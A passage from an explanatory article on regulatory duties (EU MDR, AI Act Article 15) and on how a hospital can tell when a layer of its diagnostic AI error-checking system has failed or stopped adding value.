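The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices in use with a system that can identify when corrective action is needed, as Koch and colleagues explain. A batch test could be part of that system. After an alarm, the manufacturer would look for the cause and reassess the risks, and it would have to inform the authorities if it took corrective action.

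Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. It allows robustness to be achieved through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require an ensemble, an anomaly score or any other particular layer. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a change to the law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028.

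### Signs that a layer has stopped helping

The hospital can notice a failing layer only if it records the reviewer's decision, any later diagnosis, and every layer's score, including the scores for predictions that pass.

It is a warning sign when reviewers overrule every alarm. If one alarm in five normally reveals an error, the chance of 20 in a row revealing none is about 1%. The cutoff may be out of date, or the classifier may have stopped making that kind of error. Tired reviewers may also have begun to dismiss alarms without looking, so someone who hasn't seen their decisions should check a sample before anyone loosens the cutoff.

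Having no alarms at all is often more worrying. A layer with a false-alarm rate of 3% should flag about 12 correct predictions a day at this hospital, so even one day without alarms almost certainly means something has broken. A rule that rarely applies, such as the one about missing gallbladders, will normally raise no alarms, but the hospital can test it by regularly submitting a made-up record that breaks it.

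A layer may also work as designed but flag only predictions that another layer already rejects. To check, the hospital can count the errors in its records that only this layer caught. If the layer caught 100 errors and other layers also caught every one of them, the share that only this layer catches is probably below 3%, and its computing and maintenance costs may no longer be justified.

However, an anomaly score may have caught nothing new all year only because no patient had an unfamiliar condition. Before removing it, the hospital should run the whole system on archived scans of such conditions and see which errors get through without the score.
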